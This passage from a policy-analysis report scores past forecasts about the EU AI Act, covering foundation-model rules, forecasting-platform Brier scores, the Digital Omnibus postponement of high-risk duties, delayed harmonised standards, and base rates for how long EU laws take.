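| Late 2022 | BusinessEurope | Demand | No broad rules on general-purpose AI | Not met |
| Apr 2023 | Signatories, in Tech Policy Press | Demand | Cover more than chatbots | Partly met: Commission guidelines focus on large models that generate language |
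| Nov 2023 | France, Germany, Italy | Demand | A code of conduct instead of binding rules | Not met, though a code can show compliance |
| Nov 2023 | Reuters, in TechInformed | Forecast | Their agreement will speed up the talks | Wrong |
| Nov 2023 | Agence Europe | Forecast | A graduated compromise is receding | Wrong |
| Nov 2023 | Taylor Wessing | Forecast | The dispute could jeopardise the Act | Cannot be scored |

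The campaigners' demands match the final law fairly well. But like those of the DSA's critics, they are weak evidence of foresight, because the same groups asked for many other changes. Their documents were more useful for describing the gap in the proposal and explaining why pressure to close it would grow as more companies built on the same few models. None of the campaigners anticipated an upper tier based on computing power. The forecasts of November 2023 did not include probabilities, unlike the answers to a question about foundation models on the forecasting platform Metaculus.

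### Was ChatGPT a shock?

David Haber, who heads an AI security company and advised the EU on the Act, believes ChatGPT upended it. In *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act* (2024), he recalls that most discussions before late 2022 were about narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or credit scoring. He writes that the arrival of generative AI then left the Act hanging "by a thread", and that policymakers responded with a fairly small addition to the original framework.

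Several facts support Haber's account. Stanford researchers coined the term "foundation model" only in August 2021, four months after the proposal. Apart from the transparency rules already in the proposal, no Council draft before ChatGPT had special duties for systems that generate text or images. The strictest text came from Parliament seven months after ChatGPT's release, and journalists partly attributed the delay in Parliament's vote to new AI systems.

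The drafts suggest that negotiators were already considering rules for foundation models before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that only the strength of the rules was uncertain. The Slovenian text is dated 29 November 2021, a year and a day before the release. The French draft, written six months before the release, would have put heavier duties on many developers than the final Act does. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI* described the question as "hotly debated" as the negotiations approached their critical stages.

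The drafts are better evidence than Haber's account, because they date from the time and Haber was writing after the deal. They show that anyone following the Council in 2022 could have known that the final Act might regulate general-purpose AI. But "only the strength was uncertain" understates the remaining uncertainty. Within thirteen months the Council had gone from no duties for developers to most of the high-risk requirements, and then to a promise of some requirements later, so an AI company still could not tell what duties it would face.

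ChatGPT's effect on the rules is hard to measure because Parliament had not settled its position before ChatGPT came out, which leaves no earlier version to compare with the article it passed. Parliament might well have gone further than the Council anyway, as it did on fines in the GDPR and on advertising in the DSA. But ChatGPT is probably why the duties applied to every model rather than depending on a high-risk use.

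In mid-2022, a careful forecaster could reasonably have put the chance of some binding duty on developers at well over half. The French draft contained one, campaigners were pressing Parliament for more, and the main opposition came from business. But the forecaster would have had almost no reason to predict two tiers with a threshold of 10^25 operations. A year later, after Parliament's vote, the estimate for binding duties should have risen to perhaps 85 or 90%, because dropping them would have required Parliament to give up its best-known addition. The three governments' paper justified lowering the estimate in November 2023, but the approaching elections gave both sides a reason to compromise.

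Unlike the DSA's crisis mechanism, general-purpose AI was in the AI Act's drafts for two years before the deal, so observers who missed it altogether had failed to read them.

### Two disputes that were there from the start

Some of the Act's most contested rules were in the Commission's proposal, so forecasters had a text to work from. One of these rules banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for victims of crime, imminent threats and suspects of serious offences. The Slovenian draft of November 2021 slightly extended the list of exceptions and let others use the technology on behalf of the police. Statewatch published the draft under the headline *Council aims to simplify use of mass biometric surveillance*. The Council's position a year later kept the exceptions, but Parliament voted in June 2023 to remove them all.

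A user called Ariel, who had watched Parliament's debate that month, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that, as things stood, live biometric monitoring by police "will not be allowed" and only searches after an incident would remain, with special approval. That forecast was wrong. The final Act allows live monitoring under three exceptions close to those the Commission proposed, with some tighter conditions. For example, police may use it to search for a suspect only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three in the proposal.

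Ariel described Parliament's position accurately and then treated it as the likely result. But governments run the police, and they had defended the exceptions since 2021. Anyone who predicted in April 2021 that the Commission's rule would stay roughly the same would have been right, even without following the negotiations. The same method would have failed for foundation models, because the Commission's proposal had no rule on them.

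The definition of AI, which determines what software the Act covers, was also disputed from the start. The Commission's definition listed techniques, including statistical methods that ordinary software has used for decades, and critics thought it too broad. To exclude traditional software, the Slovenian draft added a requirement that a system be able to work out how to reach its goals "by learning, reasoning or modelling". Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* noted the narrowing at the time. The Council's final position dropped the statistical methods and kept machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

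Parliament wrote a new definition of AI. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023) for the committee vote shows at least nine rival amendments to the definition alone, all of which would fall if members accepted the compromise text. GALA reported that the compromise followed the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a law firm commentary, describes it as entirely different from the earlier versions.

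The final Act has no list of techniques. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, wording that largely follows the OECD's. The recitals of the Slovenian draft had already described AI systems as able "to infer the way to achieve" human goals. A prediction in December 2021 that the final definition would leave out ordinary software would have been right. It would have been much harder to predict that the negotiators would borrow their wording from the OECD, which revised its own definition only in November 2023.

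## What forecasting platforms said, and how they scored

Forecasting platforms are websites where members of the public predict events by giving a probability or a date. Several ran questions on the AI Act. Their final forecasts were mostly good, but at least one crowd had been badly wrong for months beforehand.

### How the platforms combine forecasts

On Metaculus, users enter a probability for a yes-or-no question, or a spread of dates for a "when" question, and can change it until the question closes. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a community prediction, normally a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It often hides this figure at first so that early users think for themselves. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) tested language models on 31 questions from a forecasting tournament, and the community prediction was still hidden on 15 of them when the researchers collected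 their data.

Good Judgment Open is the public site of a forecasting company that the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded. Its users have no special training, and each forecast consists of a probability and a written reason. The site's crowd forecast draws on the more recent entries. *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) found that a program using the written reasons along with the question was more accurate than a weighted average of the probabilities during the first three quarters of the time a question was open.

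Manifold is a play-money prediction market where anyone can open a question. The price of "yes" serves as the probability, and a handful of traders can set it.

### The questions and their scores

*When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (Schoenegger, 2021), a Metaculus question, opened on 21 December 2021 and drew 55 forecasters. The final community forecast was for passage on 30 May 2024. Metaculus resolved the question as 21 May 2024, the day of the Council's final vote, so the forecast was nine days too late. Measured against the signature on 13 June, it was two weeks too early.

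The other questions had yes-or-no answers. The table gives the last recorded probability for each and the resulting Brier score.

| Question | Source | Opened | Forecasters | Chance of "yes" | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament endorses its mandate before 16 June 2023 | Metaculus | 3 June 2023 | 33 | 62% | Yes | 0.14 |
| The Act regulates foundation models | Beck and colleagues, on Metaculus | 10 Oct 2023 | 92 | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
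| Publication before 25 May 2024 | Good Judgment Open | 22 Dec 2023 | 40 | 16% | No | 0.03 |
| Parliament passes rules on AI personhood | Metaculus | – | 26 | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| EU announces a new agency for the Act before 2025 | Manifold | – | 5 | 32% | Yes | 0.46 |
| Commission designates a systemic-risk model by end of 2025 | Metaculus | 18 Nov 2025 | 85 | 35% | Unconfirmed | 0.12 if no, 0.42 if yes |

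The 62% forecast on Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) looks too low. The committees had approved the text on 11 May, and Digital Watch's *European Parliament moves closer to adoption of AI Act* had reported that the full Parliament would vote in mid-June. Parliament almost never rejects a committee mandate at that stage. Forecasters had some reason for doubt, since the vote had slipped repeatedly that spring and Table.Media warned on 12 June that the compromise might collapse. Parliament endorsed the mandate on 14 June, two days before the deadline. A forecast of 90% would have scored 0.01.

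In Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023), the crowd's final forecast correctly favored the Act not being published by the question's deadline. The Official Journal published it on 12 July 2024, nearly seven weeks after that date. The crowd was small, with 40 people making 196 forecasts, compared with an average of 156 people and 464 forecasts on the site's older questions.

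The question with the worst score was Metaculus' *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?*. It probably concerned Parliament's February 2017 resolution on robotics, which asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons". The resolution was not binding, and the Commission never proposed the idea as law. Forecasters who took "pass rules" to mean legislation had good reason to answer "no", so part of the poor score comes from the question's wording.

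Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency* had a similar weakness. It stood at 32% at one point in 2024 and resolved "yes" in January 2025, presumably because the Commission had set up an AI Office to supervise general-purpose models. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, so a strict reader would not call it an agency.

### Why the last forecast flatters a platform

Forecasting takes less foresight as a deadline approaches. The Council had voted only four days before Good Judgment Open's question closed, so by then the Act clearly would not be published in time, and the final 16% was easy to reach.

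The site's own scores show that the crowd had done much worse before that. Good Judgment Open scores each forecaster every day and adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those used here. It also publishes a relative score, which compares a forecaster's daily scores with the crowd's median. The most accurate forecaster on the AI Act question had a relative score of −0.98. Since nobody can score below 0, the crowd's median must have averaged at least 0.98, which is 0.49 on the scale used here. Answering 70% "yes" every day for five months would have given the same score, and always answering 50% would have given 0.25. So for much of that time the typical forecaster expected publication by 25 May and was wrong, although the final forecast scores 0.03.

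Metaculus also normally averages its scores over a question's life. Its baseline score for an event that happens is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to "yes". A forecast of 50% earns 0 and a forecast of 100% earns 100. On the personhood question, the crowd scored −142, equivalent to a steady forecast of 19%. Its final forecast of 25% would have earned −100. On Parliament's mandate, the crowd scored 36.6, equivalent to a steady 64%. That is slightly better than the final forecast of 62% in the table, so scoring only the final forecast does not always make the crowd look better.

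An extreme case is Manifold's *When will the third draft of the EU AI Act Codes*, on the code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. The market gave 99% to the correct answer, but it had three traders and settled in mid-May 2025, two months after the draft came out on 11 March, when the answer was already on the Commission's website.

The same problem affects the two best results on Metaculus. Beck, Aldred and Morrison (2023) opened *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* five weeks before France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules. Metaculus settled the question on 12 July 2024, seven months after negotiators had agreed to include such rules, so forecasters could reach the closing 99% just by reading the deal. The real test was the crowd's forecast in mid-November 2023. A crowd that had dropped to 50% would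 have scored 0.25 that day, and one that had held at 85% would have scored 0.02. We cannot tell from the closing figure which of these is closer to what the crowd forecast.

The crowd's final forecast put the date of the Act at 30 May 2024, but by then lawyers were also within two months of the correct date, so it is not evidence that the crowd did better than they did. The crowd's forecast from December 2021 would be more comparable. Law firms and the Commission had mostly predicted that year that the Act would become law in 2022 or 2023, so if the crowd already expected 2024, it would have beaten nearly all of them. Scores from Metaculus's "spot scoring time", which is set shortly after a question opens, would be a fairer basis for comparison. That time was 23 December 2021 for this question and 13 October 2023 for the one on foundation models.

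### Questions from 2025 and 2026

After the Act's adoption, the questions turned to how the Commission would apply it. Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) asked whether the Commission would name a model as having systemic risk by 31 December 2025. It was open from 18 to 19 November and ended at 35%. Unlike most of the other forecasts, this one was made before the outcome was known, six weeks ahead of the deadline. It may have been too high, because the Act presumes that any model above the computing threshold has systemic risk, so the Commission had little need to designate the largest models. Whether it designated any in time is unconfirmed.

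Metaculus' *Will the European Commission’s AI Office publish a revised draft* is also about the code of practice. It drew 114 forecasters, the most of any question here, and resolved as "no". Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* is a market on whether authorities will act against a leading AI developer in 2026. Eleven traders put the probability at 63% in May 2026, and the market runs until 31 December. The threshold is low because either a formal request for information or a fine would count.

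None of these platforms seems to have hosted a prominent question on the largest change to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The postponement would have suited a forecasting platform well, since it had a clear deadline and companies had money at stake in the outcome.

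There was little interest in EU law elsewhere either. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many AI scientific publications will be published by EU institutions* (2022), a question on a fourth platform that has since closed, was about the EU and AI but concerned research output, not legislation.

### What nobody asked

Most of these questions were about a date or whether some rule or body would exist, and none were about what a rule would require. The question on foundation models would have resolved as "yes" under either Parliament's strict article or the much lighter chapter in the final Act, so a developer could not tell from the 99% forecast whether it would have to test its models or only document them.

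Questions about wording are harder to settle. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection for forecasting tournaments by the consultancy Arb Research, marks some questions as impossible to resolve with reasonable effort. It notes that Metaculus wants explicit and rigorous questions, while Manifold has more of an "anything goes" attitude. One remedy it suggests is a council to judge unclear cases. Metaculus based a series that covered the AI Act on this collection, according to *Metaculus launches Future of AI series*.

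But forecasting questions about many clauses don't need a council to settle them. For example, forecasters could have given a number for the GDPR's maximum fine when Parliament wanted 5% of turnover and the Council 2%. They could also have given a probability that the AI Act would let police use live facial recognition to look for suspects. Anyone could settle either question by reading the Official Journal.

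A crowd's average score also leaves out rules nobody would have thought to ask about in advance, such as the AI Act's computing threshold or the DSA's emergency powers.

### How much a handful of scores can show

The three settled questions on the AI Act from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open have an average Brier score of 0.06. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which collects published scores, gives a worse score of 0.096 for superforecasters (the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments) on a broad set of questions. Adding the questions on personhood and the new agency raises the average to 0.24, about the same as answering 50% to everything. Replacing the score of Good Judgment Open's final forecast with its median forecaster's average score, which was 0.49 at best, raises the average for the first three questions to 0.21.

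Luck could produce differences as large as these. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of three independent events, and 80% is the correct probability each time. All three will happen about half the time, for an excellent average score of 0.04. Exactly one will fail to happen 38% of the time, for an average of 0.24, which is barely better than answering 50% to every question. The AI Act questions were also not independent, because they all followed one law's calendar and a single long delay would have changed several answers.

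The scores suggest that crowds easily followed the procedure in its last weeks. But the months of error on Good Judgment Open came after the provisional agreement, when a law's date is supposed to be easy to forecast. The crowd seems to have underestimated how long the checks on the wording and the final votes would take, and law firms that expected publication in May made the same mistake.

### Forecasts by AI systems

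Metaculus included forecasts by bots in its 35% estimate on systemic-risk models and gave every forecast the same weight.

Evidence on how well language models forecast comes mostly from other subjects. *Foresight Arena* lists a score of 0.136 for the best model in a 2024 test and 0.122 for the best model that could also see the crowd's forecast. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, the median of twelve models scored 0.20 and the human crowd scored 0.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of that study's 31 questions concerned an EU law. Current models are far more capable than those of 2023 and 2024, so these scores probably understate how well AI can forecast now.

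The models in that study leaned towards "yes". Their median forecast was 60%, but only 45% of the events happened. This matters for legislation because most forecasting questions about a law are about whether something will happen by a given date, and officials have repeatedly set dates for EU laws that were too early. A model with the same lean would also expect events too early.

Researchers cannot easily test how well a current AI model forecasts the GDPR, the DSA or the AI Act, because its training data contain the outcomes. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites an experiment in which models told to "pretend not to know" past events did not reliably do so.

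The closest test on EU legislation avoided the problem by using an older model. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) covered 47 important votes from 2024, including the final vote on the AI Act. Its main model, Meta's Llama 3, had finished training before the first of these votes. For each of 710 members, the model received a short description, such as name, country and party, and the speeches that the groups' representatives had made before the vote, with the names of speakers and parties removed. The model then had to vote as that member would.

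The model predicted individual votes with a weighted F1 score of 0.793 out of 1, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and misses for each kind of vote. Always predicting "for" would have scored 0.666. A simpler program that judged only whether a group's speaker sounded favourable, and applied the answer to the whole group, scored 0.762, so the descriptions of individual members added little. The model correctly predicted a political group's majority position in 86% of cases, but it almost never predicted an abstention. On the AI Act, it was right about six of the seven groups, but it predicted that the far-right Identity and Democracy group would vote against, and the group voted for.

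This result is good, but companies face a different task. The method needs speeches from the debate, so it works only just before the vote, when a law's passage is rarely in doubt. Kreutner and colleagues did not try to predict when a vote would take place or what the text would contain.

In February 2024, a user commenting on Manifold's *When will the EU adopt the Cyber Resilience Act?* posted an answer from Microsoft's Bing chatbot that the act, which covers the security of connected products, was expected to enter into force in early 2024. It entered into force in December, an error of +9 months. In July 2023, another user had passed on a timetable from a chat group that put the first trilogue in October, a deal in December at the earliest and Parliament's final vote in March or April. The trilogues began in September, the deal came on 30 November, and Parliament voted in March.

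## Predictions of when the AI Act's duties would start to apply

When lawmakers write a start date into a law, they are predicting that regulators, guidance and companies will be ready by then. For the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, negotiators chose 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start.

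If the new dates hold, the original ones were 16 and 12 months too early. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every change to the 2024 text, and the main changes to the timetable are below.

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 text | Start date now | Change in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | 2 Feb 2025 | Same | 0 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 Aug 2025 | Same | 0 |
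| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 | +4 |
| National test environments ("sandboxes") | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Aug 2027 | +12 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2027 | +16 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 Aug 2027 | 2 Aug 2028 | +12 |
| Ban on apps that create fake nude images | None | 2 Dec 2026 | New |

### The missing standards

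The high-risk rules are general. They require a system to be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, for example, but give no figures or test methods. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request to supply these. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. A company can comply without a standard, but it must then show on its own that its methods are good enough.

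In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity, by April 2025. Parliament had not yet voted on its position on the AI Act, so their experts started from a proposal that was still changing. In September 2024 the two bodies reported "significant delays", according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The decision replaced the first request with one that matched the final Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later.

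The standards bodies had already made clear that they could not meet such a deadline. In April, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the bodies expected the work to extend into 2026. Slides that the bodies' committee prepared for governments that September, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025), give the new deadline as August 2026. However, the Commission's decision, which is the authority on this, gives the deadline as 2025.

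The slides attributed the delay to the technical difficulty of the work, the need for consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. In October 2025 the boards of the two bodies took what they called exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

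The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management in companies that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026, but the Commission did not publish the reference in the Official Journal until 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It gained legal effect only then, 18 months after the first deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service noted that the rest were still in development a week later. Under the original timetable, companies would have had to meet the high-risk rules for ten weeks without any standard they could legally rely on.

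Governments were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the Act, missing the August 2025 deadline. Lawmakers gave both delays as reasons for the postponement in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

### What officials said before November 2025

Warnings came well before the Commission acted. In December 2024, 20 months before the high-risk rules were due, Sven Stevenson of the Dutch data protection authority told Euronews that time was "starting to run out". When the standards bodies confirmed in April 2025 that the standards were delayed, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that standards were not mandatory. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* that the Commission might offer companies "temporary alternative solutions".

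On 6 June 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, told ministers that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts" of the Act, according to IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts* reported that Poland, which chaired the Council, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism at the same meeting. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* that Czechia wanted a two-year postponement. Virkkunen then told Politico that the Commission would decide on the high-risk rules by the end of August, depending on the standards, according to Pinsent Masons.

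On 3 July nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models (Agence Europe, *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*). The next day Regnier told reporters that there was "no stop the clock" and "no pause", and that the high-risk duties would start in August 2026 (Foo, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*). Later that month, the American law firm King & Spalding told its clients in *No Stop the Clock for the EU AI Act* (2025) that the Commission had ruled out a delay. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November, four and a half months after Regnier's statement.

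Regnier was right about the law as it stood, and the Commission could not change the dates alone. But it could propose a change, and reporters were asking whether it would. A spokesman also has a reason to deny that a delay is coming, because companies that expect one stop preparing, which makes the delay harder to avoid. Such denials are therefore weak evidence about timing, as were the official targets for finishing the GDPR.

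Virkkunen's statement was more useful because it named a condition, which the April reports had shown was likely to be met. Together, the statement and the reports gave readers good reason in June 2025 to expect a postponement, but few writers made that connection publicly. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI standards, explained in a mid-2025 newsletter why the standards were late, but wrote that the Act "remains on track" for August 2026. In another post, Smith wrote that the standards would miss the deadline and that this did not surprise many of the people working on them.

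### The predictions scored

Without a platform question on the delay, the record consists of statements without probabilities.

| Date made | Who | Forecast | Outcome | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | CEN-CENELEC, in Kroet | Work on standards extends into 2026 | First standard July 2026 | Right |
| June 2025 | Virkkunen, in IAPP | A delay is possible if standards are late | Proposed Nov 2025 | Cannot be scored |
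| Mid-2025 | Virkkunen, in Pinsent Masons | Decision on a delay by end of Aug 2025 | Proposed Nov 2025 | +3 |
| Mid-2025 | Adam Leon Smith | High-risk rules apply in Aug 2026 and Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 and Aug 2028 | +16 and +12 |
| July 2025 | Regnier, in Foo | No pause; high-risk rules apply in Aug 2026 | Dec 2027 | +16 |
| Sept 2025 | Standards committee, in Council of the European Union | First standards in second half of 2026 | July 2026 | 0 |
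| Oct 2025 | CEN-CENELEC | Standards available by last quarter of 2026 | One in effect by late Oct 2026 | Open |
| By Apr 2026 | General expectation, in Mondaq | Deal on the Omnibus in late April | May 2026 | +1 |
| Spring 2026 | Mondaq | Approval by Parliament and Council within weeks | June 2026 | Right |

The outcomes of December 2027 and August 2028 are still in the future, so the errors that depend on them are provisional.

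The people writing the standards made the most accurate forecasts. They knew how far the drafts had got, and by September 2025 they expected the first standards to arrive around the time the rules were due to start, or later. None of them forecast whether late standards would change the start date itself. That required a political judgment, and most public statements that made one followed the Commission's line.

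After November 2025 the forecasts were about an ordinary legislative file with a hard deadline, and they missed by a month at most.

### How the Digital Omnibus became law

Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026. Parliament and the Council already agreed on the postponement, but they disagreed about AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery and medical devices. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that observers had expected a deal at the trilogue that began on 28 April. The talks broke up after 12 hours without one, according to Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The negotiators reached a deal in May.

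Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Parliament's press release. The Council approved it on 29 June. The presidents signed the act on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July.

The process took less than eight months from proposal to signature, about a third of the time the DSA took. Lawmakers had little choice but to move quickly, because the high-risk duties would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August, whether or not anyone was ready. They also had the act enter into force on the third day after publication, because the usual twentieth day would have been 13 August. An earlier failure to agree in April mattered because the August date was set in law rather than being a target.

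In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Negotiators dropped the condition and made the two latest dates fixed, so a forecast that copied those dates from the proposal would have been exactly right.

The postponement also exempts some systems even after the new dates, because the high-risk rules do not cover a system already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but now will have to only if it is significantly redesigned after the rules start to apply. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

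The rest of the Omnibus mostly lightens duties or reassigns them:

- Machinery leaves the direct scope of the high-risk rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.
- For other regulated products, the Commission may limit duties that existing safety law already covers.
- Companies must support their staff's knowledge of AI, where the 2024 text required them to ensure a sufficient level of it.
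- The Commission's AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only given itself more time. This criticism is fair for the standards, which the Omnibus did nothing to finish, but less fair for machinery makers.

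### The ban on apps that create fake nude images

The Omnibus also added a ban unrelated to the timetable. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may put an AI system on the EU market if it is meant to create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against them. Using any AI system to create such images is also illegal.

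The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not contain the ban. Parliament probably added it in its negotiating position, not in trilogue, since ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from a research project, names Michael McNamara, a rapporteur in Parliament, as one of the ban's advocates. By the April trilogue, the reported dispute was about product rules.

None of the predictions from 2025 mentioned the ban on "nudification" apps. They were about whether the Act's duties would be delayed, and the proposal did not change the Act's list of banned practices. The likely trigger came weeks after the proposal, around the turn of the year, when users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and regulators in several countries began to investigate. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble that the spread of such apps had created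 an urgent need for a ban.

A forecaster in November 2025 could have found some hints of such a ban. The Act required the Commission to review the list of bans regularly, and a 2024 directive on violence against women treated sexual deepfakes as a crime. But both had existed for more than a year without leading to a proposal. The ban became much easier to forecast after the scandal, because few politicians would oppose it and the AI Act happened to be open for amendment.

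Negotiators also added the DSA's crisis mechanism in response to an outside event, when they were already discussing the law. If Parliament adopted the nude-image ban in March, the ban was public for about six weeks before the deal and so was easier to spot in time than the crisis mechanism, which came to light less than two weeks before the DSA agreement.

### Dates that held

The GDPR applied from 25 May 2018, the date in its text, although several governments had not finished the national laws meant to accompany it. The DSA also applied on schedule, from 17 February 2024. Neither law depended as heavily as the AI Act on technical documents that others had yet to write. The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive, so national regulators already existed, and companies could prepare using its text and rules they already knew.

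The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models complicate this explanation. Their supporting code of practice was also late, and the Commission received the final version only on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. The chief executives had asked for a pause on these rules too, but the duties still began on schedule. However, the code did arrive before the deadline, and the rules affect a small number of developers. The high-risk rules affect companies and public bodies in many sectors, and governments were openly asking to delay them. Late documents alone probably do not cause a delay, but they make one much more likely when governments want it.

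The dates of December 2027 and August 2028 are forecasts as well. The Commission took three months to give EN 18286 legal effect after the standards bodies adopted it. If the other standards are finished by mid-2027 and the Commission works at the same pace, companies will have only a few months to apply them before the rules for listed uses start. The first standard took effect 18 months after the first deadline. If the others miss their late-2026 target by as much, they will arrive in mid-2028, after those rules have started. The Commission's current request to the standards bodies expires on 28 February 2027, so any extension will be an early sign of how much longer the Commission expects the work to take.

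## How long EU laws take and how many fail

Few people who forecast the GDPR, the DSA or the AI Act mentioned how long EU laws usually take. The European Parliament publishes average times for each five-year term, and political scientists have followed thousands of proposals from start to finish. A forecaster can begin with these figures and then adjust for whatever is unusual about a particular law.

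### Parliament's averages

In the term from July 2019 to July 2024, Parliament and the Council signed 415 laws under the ordinary legislative procedure, according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*. These laws took an average of 20 months from proposal to signature. The Commission withdrew 43 proposals, and about 120 were still pending when the term ended.

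Two unusual groups of laws affect the average. Parliament rushed 61 files through an urgent procedure, mostly in response to Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and these took 1.7 months on average. Without them the average for the term is 24 months, which is a better guide to how long an ordinary law takes. Another 60 laws finished at early second reading, after 39 months on average. Almost all of these were spending programmes that the Commission proposed in 2018, and they had to wait for a deal on the EU's long-term budget. Technology laws do not depend on that budget, so 39 months would be a poor forecast for one that finished at early second reading, as the GDPR did.

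The overall average has barely moved in 25 years:

| Term | First reading (months) | Second reading (months) | All laws (months) | Share finished at first reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 11 | 24 | 22 | 28% |
| 2004–2009 | 16 | 29 | 21 | 72% |
| 2009–2014 | 17 | 32 | 19 | 85% |
| 2014–2019 | 18 | 39 | About 20 | 89% |
| 2019–2024 | 17 | 39 | 20 | 86% |

The figures for the first three terms come from the European Parliament's *Activity Report on Codecision and Conciliation*, and the later figures for each reading come from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP*. The 2014–2019 total is a weighted average of the figures for each reading.

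First and second readings both became slower, but the average total time stayed between 19 and 22 months because negotiators now settle many difficult laws at first reading that would once have gone to a second or third. These laws raise the first-reading average but finish sooner than they would have before. The average total time is therefore a better basis for a forecast than the average for one reading, since nobody knows when a law is proposed at which reading it will finish.

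### Where the three laws fall

The best source on how widely the durations vary is *In the shadow of the European Council*, by Bressanelli, Koop and Reh. It covers the files that Parliament and the Council concluded between July 1999 and August 2024, along with those still open at the end. These comprise 2,201 adopted laws, 260 proposals that the Commission withdrew or the lawmakers rejected, and 121 pending ones. Excluding the failed proposals and purely technical laws, such as those that merge old texts into one, leaves 2,139 files. The adopted laws among these took 639 days on average, or 21 months, and a tenth took more than three years.

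By this measure, the DSA took a typical 22 months, and its companion, the Digital Markets Act, took exactly the average time. The AI Act took 38 months, just inside the slowest tenth of laws, and the GDPR took 51, well inside it.

If someone drew three laws at random, the chance that at least two would come from the slowest tenth is under 3%. But the GDPR and the AI Act are famous partly because governments, companies and campaigners fought over them, and those fights took time, so they are not random draws. A forecaster who compares the next big technology law with all EU laws, including routine changes to fishing quotas and customs rules, will probably expect it too early.

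### Would the average have beaten the first predictions?

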